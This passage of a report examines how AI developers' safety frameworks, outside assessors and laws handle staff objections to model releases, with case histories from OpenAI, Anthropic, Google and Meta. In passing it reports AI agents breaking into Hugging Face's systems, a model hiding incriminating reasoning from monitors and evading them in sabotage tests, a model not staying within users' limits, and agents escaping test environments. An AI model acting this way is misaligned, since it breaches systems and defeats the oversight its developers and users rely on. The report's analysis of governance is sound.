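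The agency has also lost many of the people best placed to object. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees, many of them senior experts, had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined. New engineers have the same right as veterans to file an objection, but they have less experience in recognising flaws and less standing to persist when an objection could make the agency miss a deadline.

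Outsiders will also receive fewer papers automatically. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that new rules abolish the file of documents NRC staff had to disclose in contested licensing hearings, starting with hearings announced from 3 December 2026. The rules do not cover the dissent procedures, but they remove one place where opponents of a licence might have found signs of disagreement among the staff.

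## What AI developers' rules say about objections

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems decide whether to release them much as NASA decides whether to launch. Specialists test the system, a committee advises, and a few executives decide. Most of these companies publish a **safety framework**, a policy on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides. The frameworks are fairly clear about who makes the final decision but much less clear about what happens when an adviser disagrees.

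### From test results to release at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two overlapping frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, is the company's own policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California and European Union rules. Read together, they describe roughly this route to a release:

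1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities. They set scores in advance that suggest the model may have reached a higher tier of risk.
2. They weigh the scores against other evidence, such as attempts by outside experts to make the model misbehave. Whether the model has reached the tier is then a "holistic judgment".
3. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends the level and type of safeguards.
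4. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The company writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.
6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees these decisions. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has an oversight role.

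Advisers have most room to disagree at the second step. For example, the highest tier for cyber risk includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Careful advisers could look at the same results and disagree about how many systems count as "many", or about whether the testers tried hard enough, since OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. The company says it has sometimes assumed a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. An adviser who wants it to do so again is asking for caution when evidence is missing, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch.

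The written justification at the fifth step records the case for accepting the risk. OpenAI says recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform it "as available and appropriate". The Governance Framework does not require the company to include the case against, name anyone who made it or answer it. The US Energy Department's former rule for nuclear explosives reviews was stricter, because the official received both the minority's own argument and the majority's reply.

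The Governance Framework has stricter disclosure rules for changes to its own text than for decisions to reject advice. OpenAI must present a material change to the SSC and the Irish board, and publish it with reasons within 30 days. The framework sets no similar deadline for telling either body that Leadership has rejected the SAG's advice. OpenAI could therefore accept more risk than its advisers recommended without disclosing this outside the company, though it would have to announce that it was weakening a rule.

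### What the SAG's members can do

Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The Preparedness Framework provides for a record of the reports the group receives and of its decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive information.

An account of a group's reasoning can leave out some members' views. Suppose six members think a model's safeguards are adequate and a seventh, the only biologist, does not. The chair recommends release, and the record explains why. If the explanation omits the biologist's argument, the chief executive can approve the release without any record of overruling someone, because the only formal advice was to go ahead. The summary of the July 1977 NATO meeting had the same defect.

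The chief executive also has some control over who objects. A member who expects reappointment to depend on getting along with Leadership risks more by dissenting than one whose fixed term Leadership cannot renew. One-year terms can bring in people with fresh expertise, but they also let the company quietly replace a persistent critic.

### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

The SSC has more authority than most of the bodies that received dissents in earlier cases. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it.

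The committee has also become more separate from management. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several employees. Altman had left by that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

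A committee that can stop a release may reverse an executive's decision within days of an objection, but only if it knows about the objection. The Preparedness Framework lets the SSC review decisions and demand reports, which helps if it already suspects a problem. Otherwise its members could be unaware of an objection, as Jesse Moore was before the Challenger launch.

Sending every unresolved SAG objection to the SSC before release, in the objector's own words, would close this gap. The Governance Framework does not require this.

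### The rewrite and the word "may"

OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. It had also concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capability, at which the April 2025 version requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

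On 18 November, OpenAI described its newer practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The staged reviews are an improvement for anyone with doubts about a model still in training, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release decision.

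The post is less firm about the two committees, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" could reflect the number of determinations, since a company that reviews models at three stages could hardly send every determination to a committee of senior leaders, and minor ones don't need it. It could also mean that the company has kept the freedom to decide which important questions the SAG sees. The April 2025 framework, by contrast, says without qualification that the SAG makes recommendations on the safeguards that frontier models need.

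The choice of reading matters to a potential objector because a member of the SAG can object only to a determination that somebody brings to the group. If the executives who want a release also decide whether it needs SAG review, they can avoid a recorded dissent by never requesting the review. A list of determinations that must go to the group, such as any decision that a model has stayed below a danger threshold, would settle which reading applies.

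### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the most explicit rule for passing internal criticism upwards in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff wrote a report on a model's dangerous capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model could go ahead. Before a release that depended on such a report, they had to share their decision, the report and the feedback from colleagues and outside experts with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board.

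Under the policy, if a safety researcher had written in the feedback that the tests were too weak, the directors would have received the criticism before the model came out, whether or not the chief executive found it convincing. But the policy did not require people to sign their feedback or anyone to reply to it, and it did not give the Trust a vote on individual releases.

The same policy let staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer. Anthropic promised to protect these staff from retaliation, investigate their reports, and regularly tell the board about significant violations. This noncompliance reporting covers breaches of the policy, so a researcher who agrees that the officer followed every step but thinks the conclusion is reckless has no violation to report.

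Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which relies on regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. The rule about sharing feedback is from the version that 3.0 replaced.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Under the 2025 versions, when a model reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. Google has several internal councils that can do this review. Requiring a council's approval could give its members real power, as it does when the Principals Committee requires agreement, but this depends on how the council reaches a decision, and the framework does not describe a voting rule.

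Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework is closest to a simple advisory system. The research or product team reviews the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

The table covers the same questions for each company. "Not stated" means the framework named at the top of the column has no rule on that question.

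| | OpenAI (2025 and 2026 frameworks) | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Meta (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | SAG | Staff who write or comment on the reports, and outside experts | Staff who prepare the safety case | Research or product teams, and other reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body | A leadership team |
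| Are individual objections written and attributed? | Not stated | Staff give feedback, but attribution is not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who receives them automatically? | Not stated | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the feedback before release | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can the leadership override advisers? | Yes, though the board can reverse the decision | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
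| Does the company disclose an override? | It publishes its reasons for major releases, but disclosure of an override is not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A company can handle objections better than its published rules suggest. For example, a careful chair might circulate every objection with the objector's name. But outsiders and employees deciding whether to speak up cannot rely on this habit, because the next chair may drop it.

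### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations that study or test AI systems a place inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Outsiders working there could be a new audience for dissent, but the terms of their placement determine whether they hear it and can pass it on.

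The assessors have different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
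- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these tasks involves examining how OpenAI makes release decisions. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no assessor will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The closest is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, which is supposed to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

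#### Disputes

Disagreements between an assessor and the company have a clearer escalation path than disagreements between the SAG and the chief executive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says a dispute goes first to the company's point of contact, then to executives and the SSC. If that does not resolve the dispute, Transluce can raise its concerns with the SSC directly. The SSC will also receive the findings in full.

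The second provision may matter more because it applies even when there is no dispute. Unlike George Ball, who had to persuade Bill Moyers to forward bad news, Transluce does not have to persuade an executive to pass it on. If its staff conclude that OpenAI's tests miss a common form of deception, the people who can halt a release will read that conclusion in Transluce's own words.

This route has limits. The dispute procedure covers access, deletions and the other conditions of the work, but does not entitle Transluce to contest a model's release. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what the company refused. The findings will arrive after at least six weeks of work, and by then OpenAI may have released the models that prompted them.

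#### Conversations with employees

The terms make it difficult for an assessor to use employees who have objected inside the company as sources. These employees are an obvious choice because they know which tests their colleagues distrusted and which arguments were rejected.

Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the US radio network NPR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees at all and that none can read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. An assessor could therefore miss an objection that dozens of employees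 have read there.

Apollo's assessors also cannot publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently, according to terms that thezvi quotes. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

One reasonable argument for some such rule is that an employee may misunderstand another team's project or repeat a rumour, and publication would give the mistake the authority of an outside review. Attestation lets the company correct the error first. But the company has a strong interest in not confirming that a colleague objected to a release. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that she warned against a launch and that her manager ignored her. Without a document that Apollo can see for itself, it is not allowed to repeat what she said.

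The requirement to involve OpenAI could also discourage her from speaking at all. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers. thezvi writes that they were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. After that, few employees will think it safe to raise a doubt in a conversation that begins with a notice to the company.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list. It also said that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally, that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first two are useful concessions, but in both cases the company decides what happens next.

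#### Publication

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar arrangement. The company may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

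Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The public will therefore learn nothing from this assessment about OpenAI's unreleased models, which may include its most capable ones. The SSC will receive the unpublished results, so it will be the only outside check on them.

In terms of the earlier inequality, these rules raise the chance that an audience with power learns of a problem, while the company still partly controls the chance of public disclosure. The compromise is defensible if the SSC acts on what it reads. Otherwise, an assessor has little recourse beyond the right to say that something is missing.

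#### The promise of employee-like access

The arrangement is also narrower than Altman promised. In September he committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company approves the members of several of the teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also cites OpenAI's admission in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

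These criticisms are fair when measured against the promise, but OpenAI has given up more than it did before. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. Apollo alone will now have six people inside for four months, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its work. Companies can also have legitimate reasons to approve outsiders' staff. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which would be less worrying if someone else heard appeals.

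### What the laws require

Laws on AI safety mostly protect people who report wrongdoing or danger. A committee member who dissents is in a different position, because she may think everybody has obeyed the law and followed the framework but still believe the company should wait.

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, a group that would normally include the specialists on a body like the SAG.

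An employer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting a concern to a manager, a colleague with authority to correct the problem, the state attorney general or a federal authority. This protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

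The act probably protects a committee member who tells the chair, with good grounds, that a model will help its users make a biological weapon. A more typical objection, of the kind a review committee exists to discuss, is that too few tests were run to show whether the danger exists. The act might not protect that objection, because a court could decide that uncertainty about a danger is not specific or substantial enough to meet this standard.

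SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for these reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Most frameworks lack such automatic disclosure. A dissenter could use it by submitting her objection as a report, if the objection meets the act's test.

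An employee's report may reach directors too late to affect a release. Suppose a company informs its directors once every 13 weeks, and an employee submits a report at a random point in that cycle, three weeks before a launch. The directors have a 3/13 chance, or about 23 per cent, of hearing about it before the launch. Otherwise they hear about it afterwards, when it can still help them find out what somebody knew.

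The act does not require companies to publish dissents, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could therefore violate the act by announcing unanimous support from its safety committee after two members had objected, but not by saying nothing about the committee.

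#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering dissent itself. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers should promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff can challenge decisions about severe risks. Others are that staff are independent enough to assess risk without bias, that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that managers act on reports. Companies should also not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks.

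A developer could meet the code's expectation that decisions be open to challenge by holding a meeting where everyone speaks freely and nobody takes notes. Under the code, the developer should explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators contributed. The office could then ask who disagreed, but this provision does not oblige the developer to volunteer that information.

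Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so the code's language about challenging decisions does not bind it, and it must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

#### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois has taken a different approach with a law on audits of AI developers. An outside auditor may see minutes and memorandums that the public never will, and can compare them with the company's commitments. But an audit checks conduct against a standard, so requiring one does not by itself create a duty to record objections. If a framework provides for SAG recommendations but doesn't mention dissent, an auditor can confirm that a recommendation exists and find no problem, even if half the members opposed it.

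The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness and no legal force. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, by thezvi, lists voluntary commitments, robust internal control and several layers of review. A company could adopt all of these without its safety committee ever recording a disagreement.

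The accord may still have had some effect on who hears about problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. But OpenAI might have invited the assessors anyway, because Altman had made his pledge earlier in September and the company was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face break-in.

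OpenAI already has a board committee of the kind the accord envisages, which would be a natural recipient for recorded dissent. But the company's published rules do not require the SAG's chair to send the committee a member's objection before OpenAI releases the model.

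## What happened when objections were raised at AI developers

Most of the public evidence about objections at AI developers concerns OpenAI, because its former directors have testified in court, its employees have talked to reporters, and a state has sued it. The evidence varies in quality. Company documents show what a company announced, but the company chooses what goes into them. Witnesses under oath risk a perjury charge if they lie, but they can still misremember or hold a grudge. Many press reports rely on unnamed sources, and a legal complaint is one side's account, not yet tested in court.

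### The deployment safety board

Before OpenAI set up its current committees, it ran a deployment safety board jointly with Microsoft, its main investor, to review new models before release. Accounts differ on which releases the board approved.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that it had, and said the board had approved the test only afterwards. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved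 only one.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. The trial in 2026 included a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra.

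Murati's testimony supports only part of that claim. She contradicted what Altman had told her about the lawyers, but the board may still have reviewed the model. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, made the same accusation in a 2023 memo. In sworn testimony in October 2025, he said his information had come from Murati and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, so his memo is not independent evidence for her account. Murati now runs a rival company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). That makes it less likely that she invented the story to get rid of him.

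If Murati is right, Altman tried to keep a model away from the people who might have objected to it, which would have left him no dissent to override.

### The memo to OpenAI's directors

Sutskever's memo was a recorded dissent against the leader rather than against a release. He wrote the 52-page memo at the request of OpenAI's independent directors. He accused Altman in it of lying and of setting his executives against one another, and he thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent it as a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

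The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, were then ousted. The memo reached directors who had the formal power to remove Altman and used that power, but they could not make the decision last without the staff's support.

The secrecy that protected Sutskever also meant nobody checked his claims. He had not asked the company's lawyer or other colleagues about several things Murati told him, and he later said the episode taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. Under NASA's process, in which each side approves a joint memorandum, somebody would probably have noticed these gaps.

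Whether this was a dispute about safety depends on how safety is defined. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the dismissal, attributed it to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety, according to The Japan Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman returns to board after probe clears him* (2024). McCauley testified that the directors doubted what the chief executive was telling them. But directors who can't rely on what they hear about a safety review can't oversee safety, even if the products turn out to be harmless. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, made a similar argument in court, though he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

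Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with directors. Zilis has four children with Musk, so she isn't a neutral witness. If her account is accurate, the directors could object only after the release because they hadn't known it was coming.

The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about the company's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not establish which models the safety board approved.

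### The well-being advisers and adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced on X, without warning his staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Only hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI. The company briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and its members unanimously opposed it. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarised its account. The advisers argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age checks. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

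OpenAI had already told the council it meant to go ahead despite these concerns. In early March it postponed the launch planned for the first quarter, but said the feature was still coming. By 27 March it had shelved the feature indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026).

This is the most promising case of constraint at OpenAI. Altman had committed himself to the plan in public, the advisers opposed all of it, and the company backed down within three months. But several other things could explain the retreat:

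- **Age checks.** OpenAI's system at times classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate could have given roughly 12 million of them access.
- **Staff concerns.** Employees had warned about compulsive use, and the company was struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of abuse.
- **Lawsuits.** Families were already suing over deaths in which they said ChatGPT had played a role.
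- **Strategy.** OpenAI was moving its effort from consumer experiments to business customers and coding tools.

In March, OpenAI said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. The advisers may well have influenced the decision by contributing to those concerns. But when OpenAI heard their objection in January, it said it would continue with the plan. As with Carter's plan for South Korea, the leader retreated only after other pressures had added to the original objection.

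The timing also leaves the role of publicity unclear. The Journal's account of the vote seems to have appeared after the first postponement, so fear of public criticism cannot easily explain that delay unless the company expected a leak. Such fear could help explain the firmer decision later in the month.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

No one is publicly known to have prompted OpenAI's most important changes of plan in 2026 by raising an objection. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for GPT-6 Astra. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August under stricter security rules, according to its account of the release. The break-in is enough to explain the pause, whether or not anyone objected in a meeting.

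OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) contains findings that a cautious adviser could have used to argue for delaying the release. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in the reasoning it writes out before acting, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI judged these risks manageable because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor and because the company had added more monitoring.

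The overview gives the evidence on both sides but doesn't name a committee, report a vote or describe a dissenting view. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the SAG's members all agreed or some argued for a delay, or what the SSC asked before the release.

Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set during internal tests. It is fairly clear that OpenAI wanted to release the model and then dropped the plan, but not who, if anyone, objected. If everybody accepted the test results, an objection may have been unnecessary. Somebody still had to decide that the failure was serious enough to stop the release, and it could have been Altman, a researcher or a director on the SSC. Outside pressure over the Hugging Face break-in may also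 have influenced the decision.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Financial Express, they published a letter on 8 October to the company's directors, the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and protect open discussion. They also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

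All three had worked on sensitive safety questions. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He had also warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni worked on the same problem with outside groups. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of AI companies used the term in an open letter in July.

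The table gives each researcher's account, drawn from their letter and posts on X. OpenAI has not confirmed their accounts of what it told them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
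| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The three also denied leaking details of harder-to-monitor model designs to the news site The Information.

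OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations. It did not publish the investigation's findings because it keeps most employment matters private and thought a public argument would be unproductive.

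The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a rule that managers normally overlook but choose to enforce because that employee has become a nuisance. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated colleagues who wrote to METR in the same way, or opened the wrong email, but had not criticised the company. OpenAI has the records needed to make that comparison, but they aren't public. The October press reports mention no finding by a court or regulator.

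Korbak wrote that nobody had given him details of what he had said or done, and that "nothing was put in writing", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also reported. Written reasons would have let him dispute the charge and, if the company had shared the general rule with staff, shown his colleagues where the limit was. Without them, even employees who believe OpenAI's account have reason to avoid outside evaluators. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they raised c, the expected cost of objecting in the earlier inequality.

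The letter may have had some effect. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to distance itself from METR, but the company included METR among its embedded assessors in November. However, Altman had promised outside evaluators before the dismissals, and on 9 October OpenAI said it was already finalising contracts. The letter could have made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw, but nothing suggests that the company had intended to.

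OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that the company had formally warned him for sharing a memo about weak security with directors. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him because of his concerns. Two such disputes are a reason for suspicion, but the resemblance could also be innocent. Safety researchers who work with directors and outside experts handle and share more sensitive information than most employees, so they have more opportunities to break the rules on it.

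### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is the best-documented disagreement of 2026, because METR published its reasons and a record of the process. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this claim.

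Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent.

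Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

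Nearly a third of the respondents had first given answers that were inconvenient for Anthropic's conclusion, and the report's summary left those answers out. Anthropic was not hiding the five original answers, since it had disclosed them in an earlier document about the model. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but it warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Contacting only the people who reported higher risk could also correct answers that overstated the risk while leaving those that understated it.

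METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. It replied that AI could speed up progress dangerously without full automation, for example by doing all the programming and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. An outside reviewer limited to answering yes or no would have appeared to endorse the report, and readers would not have learned about the weakness of the survey.

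METR's objections had little effect on Anthropic. METR expected the company to correct its statement about the respondent who had not answered, and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction. The correction would show that METR clearly influenced one sentence. The review could not have constrained the model's release, because the model was already in use when METR began its official review on 6 March. METR sent its list of disagreements on 25 March and published the review on 8 May.

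Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it requested no redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. The company has permitted other criticism. In March, METR (2026) had already found several weaknesses in the reasoning of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2025) had published a review of a similar report on older models the previous October.

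Outside review still happens only if someone requests it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Objections at Google and Meta

The clearest success at Google was a 2018 petition in which thousands of employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Some resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Google had wanted the work, and no obvious event other than the employees' opposition explains the decision, though press criticism added to the pressure. The signatories could succeed without persuading Pichai because skilled engineers could leave and were hard to replace.

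A similar attempt at Google DeepMind had no comparable result. About 200 employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. The following February, Google removed a public pledge not to use AI for weapons. The letter had far fewer signatures than the 2018 petition, and by then Google faced much stronger competition for government work.

These campaigns were about customers, and the objectors were not part of a committee reviewing a model. The assessments that come closest are confidential. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Google and Meta took part, examined whether AI agents used inside four developers could operate without permission. It did not examine how managers treated colleagues who objected to a release.

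In January 2026, a New Mexico court made public internal Meta documents that the state's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit. They included warnings from safety staff about companion chatbots that could have romantic or sexual conversations with minors. The state alleges that Meta went ahead anyway, while Meta says the state has quoted the documents selectively.

### What California's lawsuit could reveal

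A California lawsuit could make similar records from OpenAI public. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The complaint followed the Hugging Face break-in, which Bonta called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping from their test environment.

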